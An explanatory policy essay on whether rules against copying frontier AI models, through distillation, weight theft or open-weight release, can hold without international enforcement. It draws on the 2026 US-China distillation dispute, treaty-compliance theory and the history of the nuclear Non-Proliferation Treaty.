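# Can norms against the spread of frontier AI models hold without international enforcement?

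## How AI capabilities spread and what rules exist against it

Model proliferation is the spread of the most advanced artificial intelligence to actors whom its developer, or the developer's government, did not intend to have it. In 2026 it became an open dispute between the United States and China. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale, and that Beijing called the accusation unfounded. No treaty deals with the copying of AI models, and no international body is responsible for judging such accusations or punishing offenders. Governments and companies still have rules against copying. Whether those rules can hold without international enforcement depends a good deal on how the copying works and who agreed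 to the rules.

### Models, weights and access

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called model weights or parameters. The developer sets these numbers in training, when the program processes enormous amounts of text on thousands of specialised chips and software repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the program's predictions. The Chinese company Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

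Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the output. Customers can type into a chat window or connect their own software through an API (application programming interface), but they never see the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer.

### Distillation, theft and publication

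Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to get higher grades.

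Distillation is itself a common and legitimate technique. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese rivals, acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which violates the terms set by the copied model's owner.

Distilled models acquire only some of the teacher model's skills. In a White House memorandum of April 2026 quoted by Asia Times, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the case for a crackdown but conceded that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Copiers also still need a student model worth improving, chips to train it on, and engineers who know what to ask the teacher model.

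A model's owner can sometimes detect that someone is copying it by collecting its answers. A single request looks like any other customer's, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of linked accounts are easier to spot. Anthropic wrote that it traced such campaigns to particular laboratories through network addresses, account data and timing. Copiers make detection harder by buying access through resellers, who mix the requests with those of unrelated customers and open a new account whenever the owner closes an old one. The owner can refuse further answers, but the copier keeps the answers it has collected and the model it trained on them.

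Stealing a model's weights gives the copier much more. The thief gets the model itself, with every ability it had on the day of the theft, and needs neither training data nor a training run. The thief does need engineers who can set the model up and chips to run it, though far fewer chips than the developer used in training. A model with 3 trillion weights at one byte each takes up about three terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. The owner may never notice the theft, because the original stays where it was and the only traces may be an unusual transfer out of the company's network or an odd pattern in an employee's log-ins. The owner also cannot get the copy back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes AI systems as "trivially copyable", and a thief can easily pass the file on. The thief does not get later versions, so a stolen model loses commercial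 value quickly as newer ones appear, but its usefulness for, say, breaking into computer systems may last much longer.

Developers of open-weight models choose to put the weights online for anyone to download. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) stresses that people who download such a model can run and adapt it without further dependence on the provider. They need hardware, but a consumer's computer is enough for the smaller models. The developer does not know who holds copies or what they use them for, and deleting the download page does not remove existing copies. The developer also gives up control of the safeguards, meaning the training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove these safeguards in minutes.

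Whether publishing a model's weights counts as proliferation depends on whose intentions matter. The developer wants strangers to have the model, but its government may not. Other governments had no say, though many would probably be glad of it. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, which are large data-centre sites that rent out computing, and only 30 of those offer the kind of chip AI needs. For the rest, downloading someone else's weights is one of the few ways to get AI capacity of their own. Under a worldwide norm against the spread of models, these countries would be expected to give that up.

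Enforcing a rule against copying depends largely on what can still be withheld from the copier. Distillation requires a steady supply of a model's answers, which the owner can cut off. Once a model's weights have been stolen or published, the owner has nothing left to withhold. Every copier still needs chips, which is a large part of why governments that want to slow the spread use chip controls. The routes can also combine, as when a company distils a rival's model and then publishes its own weights, making the borrowed skills available to everyone. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of China's AI industry according to which other Chinese laboratories acquire extracted skills partly in this way, which measures against named companies cannot easily prevent.

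### Norms, treaties and who does the punishing

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how people, companies or states should behave, such as queuing at a bus stop. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Under a postal treaty, for example, Finland's post office delivers letters with Brazilian stamps. A regime is the collection of treaties, norms, organisations and routines that governs one area of life. The regime for air travel includes a 1944 convention, a UN agency that sets standards, national inspectors, and the working habits of airlines and pilots.

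An international enforcement mechanism is a standing body or agreed procedure that can penalise a violator on behalf of the parties. A football league does this when it deducts points from a club under rules that all the clubs accepted. The nearest equivalent among states is the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that every UN member has to apply. Decentralised enforcement is punishment by individual states or companies, each acting for itself. Shopkeepers do this when, without any court ruling, one after another refuses credit to a customer who does not pay.

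Decentralised enforcement can be harsher than centralised enforcement. A town's shopkeepers can make life harder for a customer who doesn't pay than a sports league makes it for a club that breaks the rules. The league hears the club's case and applies rules the club agreed to, while a shopkeeper decides based on private information that may be wrong, and may have a grudge or a competing interest.

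People who draft AI treaties have done much more work on detecting violations than on punishing them. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with a possible ban on the most advanced AI research, from rewards for whistleblowers to international search warrants. The draft treaty on which Scher builds is ambitious, but it does not set out enforcement in any detail. It would require each party to prohibit and prevent such research, and penalties such as prison sentences would presumably come from national law.

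### The rules that bear on copying today

Copied AI models have no regime of their own. Four sorts of rule, with different makers, each catch a part of the problem.

| Rule | Who made it | Whom it binds | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The AI companies | Customers who accept the terms | Use of a model's outputs to train a competing model |
| Trade-secret law | National legislatures | People and companies within reach of the country's courts | Taking confidential business information, such as unpublished weights, by improper means |
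| National export controls | Individual governments, above all the United States | Sellers of the controlled goods and, through them, foreign buyers | Supply of advanced chips and, under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres |
| The 2015 hacking pledge | Presidents Obama and Xi | The US and Chinese governments | Hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage |

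AI companies' terms of service come closest to a rule against distillation. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless the company gives permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that gets access through a reseller breaks the company's rules even before it trains a model. These terms are private contracts. A company can close an account or sue, but it may have trouble collecting a judgment from a firm whose staff and money are in another country.

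Trade-secret law applies well to stolen weights but awkwardly to distillation, because the model's owner sends the answers to anyone who pays for them. AsiaOne stated that distillation is not illegal, but US officials have warned that some collecting of answers for distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The 2015 pledge is the only rule in the table that Washington and Beijing made together, and it concerns hacking.

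None of the four has an international enforcement mechanism, but AI companies and the US government do take steps to enforce them. Companies ban accounts and build filters against distillers. The government can freeze a foreign company's assets under sanctions laws or put it on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. A bill that a House of Representatives committee approved in April 2026 would add a public list of companies that extract models. A writer for Just Security judged at the time that Washington's steps laid the groundwork for penalties but did not yet impose any.

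By November, the restrictions seemed to be having some effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.AI had missed the planned release month for its 3-trillion-parameter model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power abroad. The evidence is thin. Companies that are running late have reason to blame outsiders, and in the same week Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. Still, if the reports are roughly right, a few American companies have helped delay one competitor's model, and the US government's new chip rule may delay two competitors, all without a treaty.

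They did not get a verdict that the accused accepts. China's Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). China never agreed to let the United States rule on such disputes, and Beijing sees it as a rival judging its own case.

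### What China has and has not agreed to

China has never agreed to a rule against distillation. Its Commerce Ministry describes the practice as common and technically neutral, says the American accusations have no legal basis, and adds that some US firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Beijing also promotes distillation at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that includes support for the technique. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

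The United States has not offered China a treaty either. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and President Xi had agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, but agreeing to talk does not commit either country to anything on copying AI models.

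"Compliance" therefore means two things in this debate. A state can keep its own promise, or it can meet a standard that others assert, whether or not it accepted that standard. If hackers in the Chinese military stole the weights of an American model and gave them to a Chinese company to help it compete, Beijing would break its 2015 promise. If the company instead bought the model's answers through a reseller and trained on them, it would breach the American developer's terms and possibly American law. The Chinese state would break no promise of its own unless distillation counts as theft of trade secrets and the government knowingly supported it. In September, US agencies alleged that the government was likely aware of what the companies were doing, which is a weaker charge than support.

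American officials may call both the hacking and the distillation violations. Evidence on how well states comply with treaties they have signed is fairly directly relevant to the hacking, but only indirectly to the distillation, because Beijing denies that any rule on distillation binds it.

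## Two accounts of why states keep treaties, and what each predicts

Many international lawyers believe that states keep most of their promises to one another. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Few treaties have a court that can force a state to appear, and hardly any have something like a police force, so this record would need explaining. Two explanations have competed since the 1990s. On the managerial account, states are generally inclined to keep their word, and those that fall short are mostly confused or unable to do better, so the other parties should help them. On the enforcement account, compliance looks high because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them, and a more demanding treaty survives only if states that cheat can expect to lose by it. A rule against copying frontier models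 would be demanding for any country whose companies are behind.

### The managerial account

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), later expanded into the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995), gave the managerial account its best-known form. Abram and Antonia Chayes, both former US officials, wrote for people who draft and run treaties. They doubted that anyone could measure how often states comply, and asked how a statistician would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against all the years in which it left its other neighbours alone. They treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and supported it with arguments from efficiency, interests and norms.

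The efficiency argument is that officials have little time, and following a treaty by default saves them from deciding each time whether to comply. Ministries also run on rules, and once a treaty becomes one of those rules, an official who wants to break it has to persuade reluctant colleagues.

No state has to sign a treaty, and the negotiations give each government time to work out its interests. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department cleared the American position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and several other bodies. Governments sometimes discover interests while negotiating that they did not know they had. Chayes and Chayes suspected that a treaty its members constantly break was a poor bargain to begin with.

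On norms, they argued that states, like people, feel obliged to obey the law. Their example was the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had built a large missile defence with no treaty in place, Washington would have responded with some matching military move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship for years.

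These arguments apply poorly to OpenAI's terms of service or American trade-secret law, because nobody adjusted either to suit Chinese interests and no Chinese ministry has a routine for following them. They apply better to the 2015 hacking pledge.

If states generally mean to comply, apparent violations need an explanation other than bad faith. One that Chayes and Chayes offered is that treaties can be ambiguous. The trade agreement known as GATT banned import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for the Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that broke the agreement. Another explanation is that some governments lack the capacity to comply. A government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to cut sulphur emissions it must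 control power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money it may not have. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Some treaties also take years to carry out. Washington and Moscow gave themselves seven years to cut their strategic nuclear arsenals, and a critic who judged them in the second year would have found both far above the limits.

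The capacity problem would be acute for a rule against distillation, because companies do the copying and resellers hide it. A government that sincerely promised to stop the copying would still have to detect it.

On this view some shortfall is normal, so the parties should aim for an "acceptable level" of compliance. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to speed limits. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and nobody concludes that the limit has failed. The police mostly leave them alone as long as the excess stays within bounds. The parties to a treaty decide politically how much violation to tolerate, depending on the stakes. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only at the edge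 of a country's territory. The United States complained for years and linked the radar to progress on later arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes did allow for a tipping point, at which one flagrant violation by a major power, or enough small ones, could bring a treaty down.

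The speed-limit comparison works where harm builds up gradually or can be undone. Ten speeding cars do roughly ten times the harm of one, and a large radar built in violation of a treaty can be torn down. But if someone steals a frontier model's weights and publishes them, that one violation does nearly all the harm that a hundred could have done, so the tolerable number of such thefts might well be zero.

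On this account, parties should respond to violations by settling disputes over unclear wording, giving money and technical help to governments that lack capacity, and making every party's conduct visible. Chayes and Chayes put most weight on a process they called jawboning, in which the other parties repeatedly ask a suspected violator to explain itself, in public and in private. This clears up honest misunderstandings. A deliberate violator eventually runs out of excuses and must either comply or openly defy the rule, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

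They distrusted sanctions because sanctions cost a lot, are hard to organise and may not work. They also thought sanctions were hard to defend as legitimate, since only major powers can impose them alone, and they worried that one act of retaliation would lead to another. But they made an exception for egregious cases, and some of their own success stories involved threats. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It gave up importing ivory when Washington hinted at sanctions and the other members of the endangered species treaty threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

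### The selection effect

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is generally good and that formal punishment is rare, but disputes the conclusion that punishment therefore does not matter. It illustrates the objection with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that orchestras with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

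Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so they mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep. Because of this selection effect, a high rate of compliance does not show whether they would also keep a more demanding treaty.

Downs and colleagues compared treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggested estimating it from the state's position at signing or from the earlier trend. Many celebrated arms agreements are shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. The 1979 agreement that followed allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

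Some treaties are hard to reconcile with the claim by Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation requires enforcement. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and the later treaty on strategic arms cut warheads by 40 percent, both without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledged such cases but replied that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow would have done without a treaty, so the cuts were less deep than they looked. This reply is more persuasive for the strategic cuts than for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

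Later researchers tried to measure the selection effect statistically. The best-known exchange concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise to let people exchange and transfer currency freely for everyday international payments, such as those for imports. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed her data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 percent. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent during roughly the last four years before signing, partly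 because the Fund encouraged governments to sign once they were ready. After correcting for unmeasured traits such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that expects to be embarrassed by a broken promise will start complying before it signs, so the treaty may have caused part of the early improvement. They also found technical faults in the correction and showed that it explained only a small part of the gap between the two estimates. For a country one year past its last restriction, the correction lowered the estimated effect from about 16 points to 13. Most of the remaining gap came from other modelling choices, especially how to handle the passage of time.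 When they compared signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories, their estimates were close to the original 27 points.

That larger figure is still only about half of the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries. By either side's estimate, much of the signatories' good behaviour reflects the kind of country that signs, though some of it probably comes from signing. The evidence covers a single monetary rule, and the Fund regularly reviews the countries bound by it, so it is a poor guide to how large either effect would be for a secretive technology.

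### How much punishment a deep agreement needs

To show why depth and punishment should go together, Downs and colleagues modeled two countries that each start with 100 percent tariffs. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own high while the other cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it recurs in every period. If one country breaks the agreement, the other also goes back to high tariffs for a set number of periods before cooperation resumes. In the model, both countries value a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now (a discount factor of 0.95).

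In the model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need the threat of longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of endless punishment supports a cut of at most 37.19 percent. That figure depends on the model's payoffs, so it is not a forecast for real trade, but the pattern holds wherever the temptation grows faster than the benefit.

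In this model, the other party to the treaty punishes cheating, without a world court or trade police. Downs and colleagues wrote that they had centralised enforcement in mind only "for convenience". They listed other ways to punish, including pressure on an unrelated issue, unilateral action and domestic law, and suspected that the most effective schemes would often be decentralised. The punishment does not have to match the harm done to the victim, but the cheat must lose at least as much as it gained by cheating.

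A simple version of the reasoning, with a chance that the cheating goes unnoticed, fits on one line:

D − C ≤ q × (C − P) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

C is a state's payoff in each period when everyone complies, D is its payoff in a period when it alone cheats, and P is its payoff in a period of punishment. The chance of detection is q, the discount factor is δ, and T is the number of punishment periods. The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the expected loss, with later losses counting for less. A state that calculates this way complies as long as the left side is no larger than the right.

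Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating once brings in 3 more than complying (D − C = 3), the cheat loses 1 in each period of punishment (C − P = 1), and δ is 0.95. If detection is certain, four periods of punishment are needed to deter cheating, because in today's terms the cheat loses about 2.7 over three periods and about 3.5 over four. If the chance of detection is one half, the punishment has to last eight periods. Below a chance of about 0.16, no length is enough, because even endless punishment takes away only 19 in today's terms, and 16 percent of 19 is about 3.

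In practice, q depends partly on how much proof the punisher requires. Downs (1998) warned in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a state which punishes on weak evidence will sometimes punish an innocent party and start a spiral of retaliation. He recommended waiting for stronger evidence and then imposing a heavier penalty. Politicians find this hard because opponents will accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait.

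The tariff model also assumes that the gain from cheating stops when the cheating stops. The cheat loses its one-sided tariff once both countries return to the agreement, but a company that has copied a model still has the copy. If a copy brings in 3 in every period from now on, it is worth 60 in today's terms, and an endless punishment of 1 per period offsets less than a third of that. To deter the copying, a punisher certain of catching the copier would have to impose a loss of about 3.2 in every period forever, which is more than the copy earns. With an even chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 6.3 per period.

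Copied models lose value as better ones appear, so the gain from commercial uses probably lasts more than one period but fades over time. The table shows the same invented numbers with a gain that lasts one period, one that halves each period, and one that never fades.

| How long the gain lasts | What it is worth today | Punishment needed if detection is certain | Punishment needed if detection is a coin toss | Lowest chance of detection that can deter |
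|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 3 | 4 periods | 8 periods | About 0.16 |
| Halves each period | 5.7 | 7 periods | 18 periods | About 0.30 |
| For good | 60 | No length is enough | No length is enough | None |

A punisher can improve these odds by acting early, before the copier has collected much, which shrinks the gain from cheating. That is possible with distillation and much less so with stolen weights. The punisher can also threaten something more valuable than the thing the rule protects. Downs stressed that a state can respond to overfishing by withholding a loan, canceling a technology transfer or stopping talks on another subject, and need not overfish in return. The formula covers only the cheat's gains and losses, though. Punishment usually harms the punisher somewhat too, and in a large group each member would rather let another do the punishing.

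### Evidence that depth and punishment go together

Downs reported a test on fifty environmental treaties in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague ones, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or domestic penalty. He and two colleagues scored each treaty for depth, meaning how much behaviour had changed since signing, and for how strongly it provided for enforcement. The correlation was 0.74, so treaties followed by larger changes tended to have stronger penalties. They admitted that their measure of depth was crude. The penalties also need not have caused the change, because governments that care more about a problem may both change more and write tougher treaties.

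Supporters of the managerial account often note that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone. Downs replied that this proves little, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out. He also doubted that ambiguity and weak capacity are always unintentional. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and a government that does not want to enforce a rule can underfund the office responsible and then blame a lack of capacity. Some violations look deliberate however they are interpreted. Downs and colleagues cited the naval limits agreed in Washington in the 1920s, under which Japan built a battleship 95 percent heavier than it had announced.

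Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and average discharges were several times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixes with oil, and nearly every owner complied. Chayes and Chayes attributed the success to a rule that shipping authorities could check easily. Downs and colleagues pointed out that a port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because inspectors could see a violation at the dockside and the port state could then deny the owner access it needed without asking anyone. Similarly, a developer that sells access to its model can cut off a distiller, if it can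 identify the distiller.

Downs and colleagues conceded that changes in technology, prices and political ideas have done more for cooperation between states than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They concentrated on enforcement because governments know more about how to use it.

### Middle positions

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, argued in his 1997 article *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* that explanations based on help or punishment leave out how an international rule becomes a domestic one. Governments, companies and campaigners deal with each other repeatedly, argue about what a rule means, and gradually write their answer into statutes, court decisions and office manuals. Officials then obey it as they would any other domestic law. The Reagan administration's missile-defence programme is a roughly similar case. According to Chayes and Chayes, Congress insisted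 on the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty, and the Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each planned test against detailed internal rules. The rules were secret, and the Soviets might well have disputed them had they seen them.

States sometimes keep treaty commitments even when a powerful state punishes them for it. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the field, describes Judith Kelley's research on the International Criminal Court. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed the court's members to promise never to surrender Americans to it, and threatened to withdraw military aid from those that refused. The promise conflicted with their existing duties to the court. Members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse, and in case studies Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, citing their earlier obligations. Botswana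 gave in. The finding supports Koh's account, at least for countries where courts and lawyers can make a government keep its commitments. Koh would expect less compliance where the ruling party stands above the courts, as it does in China.

Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that both helping and punishing depend on somebody finding out about violations. Who finds out depends on whether governments want to protect the victims, and whether the victims can easily tell that someone has broken the rule and who did it. In trade both conditions hold, so exporters notice foreign barriers and their governments file the complaint. Governments also want to detect secret weapons programmes, but the victims cannot see them, so states pay for international inspectors. Victims of human rights abuses know who is hurting them, but the abuser is often their own government, so private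 campaign groups have to help publicise the abuse.

By this reasoning, distillation resembles a trade violation, since American developers can often detect it and Washington is eager to take up their complaints. Theft of model weights is more like secret weapons development, because the owner may never notice it. In such cases, Dai expected states to monitor each other or fund a common inspectorate. No inspectorate exists for AI models, so each government depends on its own intelligence services and on what companies report.

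The political scientist Jonas Tallberg treated help and punishment as complements in *Paths to Compliance* (2002), a study of the European Union. The European Commission starts with advice and informal talks, then sends formal warnings, then takes the government to court, and can finally ask the court for a fine. Most cases end early. Tallberg argued that governments take the talks seriously because they know what follows. Few groups of states outside the EU have built such a system, and its later stages need a court that every member has accepted. For AI, advice and talks would have to be backed by threats from individual governments, which the accused state may regard as bullying.

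Scholars have since become less attached to one camp, and Simmons noted that they now mostly test particular mechanisms and borrow freely from one another. The two accounts are still useful for a new problem because they lead to different advice.

### What each account predicts about copying AI models

Both accounts concern states, and most distillers are companies, so the predictions about distillation are less secure than those about theft by government hackers.

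The managerial account suggests the following:

- Much of the quarrel over distillation is about what the rule forbids. An agreed line between ordinary distillation and theft would reduce the copying even without new penalties.
- Some copying continues because governments cannot police resellers and small laboratories. Shared methods of detection would help more than blacklists.
- States mostly keep a clear pledge against stealing weights, and breaches come from disputes over its scope or from hackers whom the leadership does not fully control. Repeated demands for an explanation, with evidence, bring many of them to an end.

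The enforcement account suggests something else:

- Distillation continues for as long as a copier expects to gain more than it loses. Clearer definitions change nothing unless a loss follows.
- If Washington and Beijing do agree on a rule, it will be a shallow one that forbids little that either was planning to do.
- A pledge against stealing weights holds only while the other side can detect thefts and makes a believable threat, and it weakens when attention moves elsewhere.
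- Because nobody can take a copied model back, security and refusal of access do more than retaliation afterwards.

A fall in copying after governments clarified a rule, with no new penalty, would count for the managerial account. If copying fell after new penalties while the rule stayed as disputed as before, that would count for the enforcement account. Real events seldom come so neatly apart, so it helps to put the same five questions to every case:

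1. How deep is the rule? If the parties would have behaved the same way without it, their compliance shows little.
2. How soon do others see cheating? Early detection shrinks the gain as well as making punishment more likely.
3. Can anyone undo the violation? A state can lower a tariff again or dismantle a radar, but it cannot make a rival forget a design.
4. Who cheats? A government can break its own promise deliberately, while a company or a rogue official may act against the government's wishes or with its quiet approval.
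5. Who punishes, and what can they withhold? The punisher may be an international body, a single powerful state or a private company, and it needs something that the cheat still wants.

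## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known attempt to stop a dangerous technology from spreading, and proposals for AI often start from it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Unlike the rules against copying AI models, the treaty is backed by international inspectors and a formal process for referring violations to the UN Security Council. But the inspectors can only report what they find, the Council has often been slow or divided, and much of the punishment has come from individual governments, above all the United States.

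### The bargain

The treaty has two classes of member. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections, and in exchange kept the right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) counts 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

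A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with up to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Raising the share, called enrichment, usually takes a plant with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the spent fuel.

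The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, audits these materials. Each country declares what it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up stray particles. Their benchmark is roughly the amount a state could make one bomb from: 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

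If inspectors find a problem, the agency's director general takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can ask the state to correct the problem, find the state in non-compliance, and report it to the Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the agency has no authority to act beyond this and in effect supplies information. Binding sanctions or the use of force require a Council resolution, which needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are also the only states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so each can block such measures against itself and its friends.

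### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. American intelligence had been making similar guesses for years. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe et al., 2019), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, quotes two examples. A 1957 CIA memorandum predicted that France and Sweden would build weapons and that West Germany would almost certainly follow France. It said that China would almost certainly seek a weapons programme within ten years, that Japan probably would too, and that Israel might in time obtain the material for a bomb. A 1958 estimate added that Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands would feel strong pressure to build weapons too. Three of those nine countries built the bomb.

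Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of "30 or 40 nuclear-armed states".

The forecasts may have been too gloomy. Most members had no programme to give up, so the promise required little of them beyond some paperwork and inspections. Sweden had seriously considered a bomb but was already abandoning the idea when the treaty opened for signature. The countries that most wanted to keep the option delayed joining. Miller notes that West Germany, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all failed to ratify at first. Because of the same selection effect, the membership list of the early 1970s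 is better evidence of who wanted a bomb than of what the treaty did.

Selection alone would miss any change the treaty made in what states wanted. Whether a government wants a bomb depends partly on whether its neighbours are getting one. A Japan under inspection gives South Korea less reason to arm, so a state might join sincerely only because others had joined too. Miller's own statistics partly support this. In a model that includes both treaty membership and dependence on the United States, each made a country significantly less likely to pursue a weapon. But the estimate for membership is open to the objection von Stein raised about the IMF, since governments that do not want a bomb are the most likely to join.

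In its first years, the treaty by itself was plainly not enough to stop countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Between 1970, when it came into force, and 1976, Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes. Libya and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while their programmes were under way. The NPT was therefore a deep agreement for perhaps one or two dozen countries, and their behaviour is the better test of what made it hold.

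### American pressure on allies

In 1971 the United States withdrew a division of its troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship and American financing for South Korea's civilian reactors. South Korea cancelled the plant early the next year.

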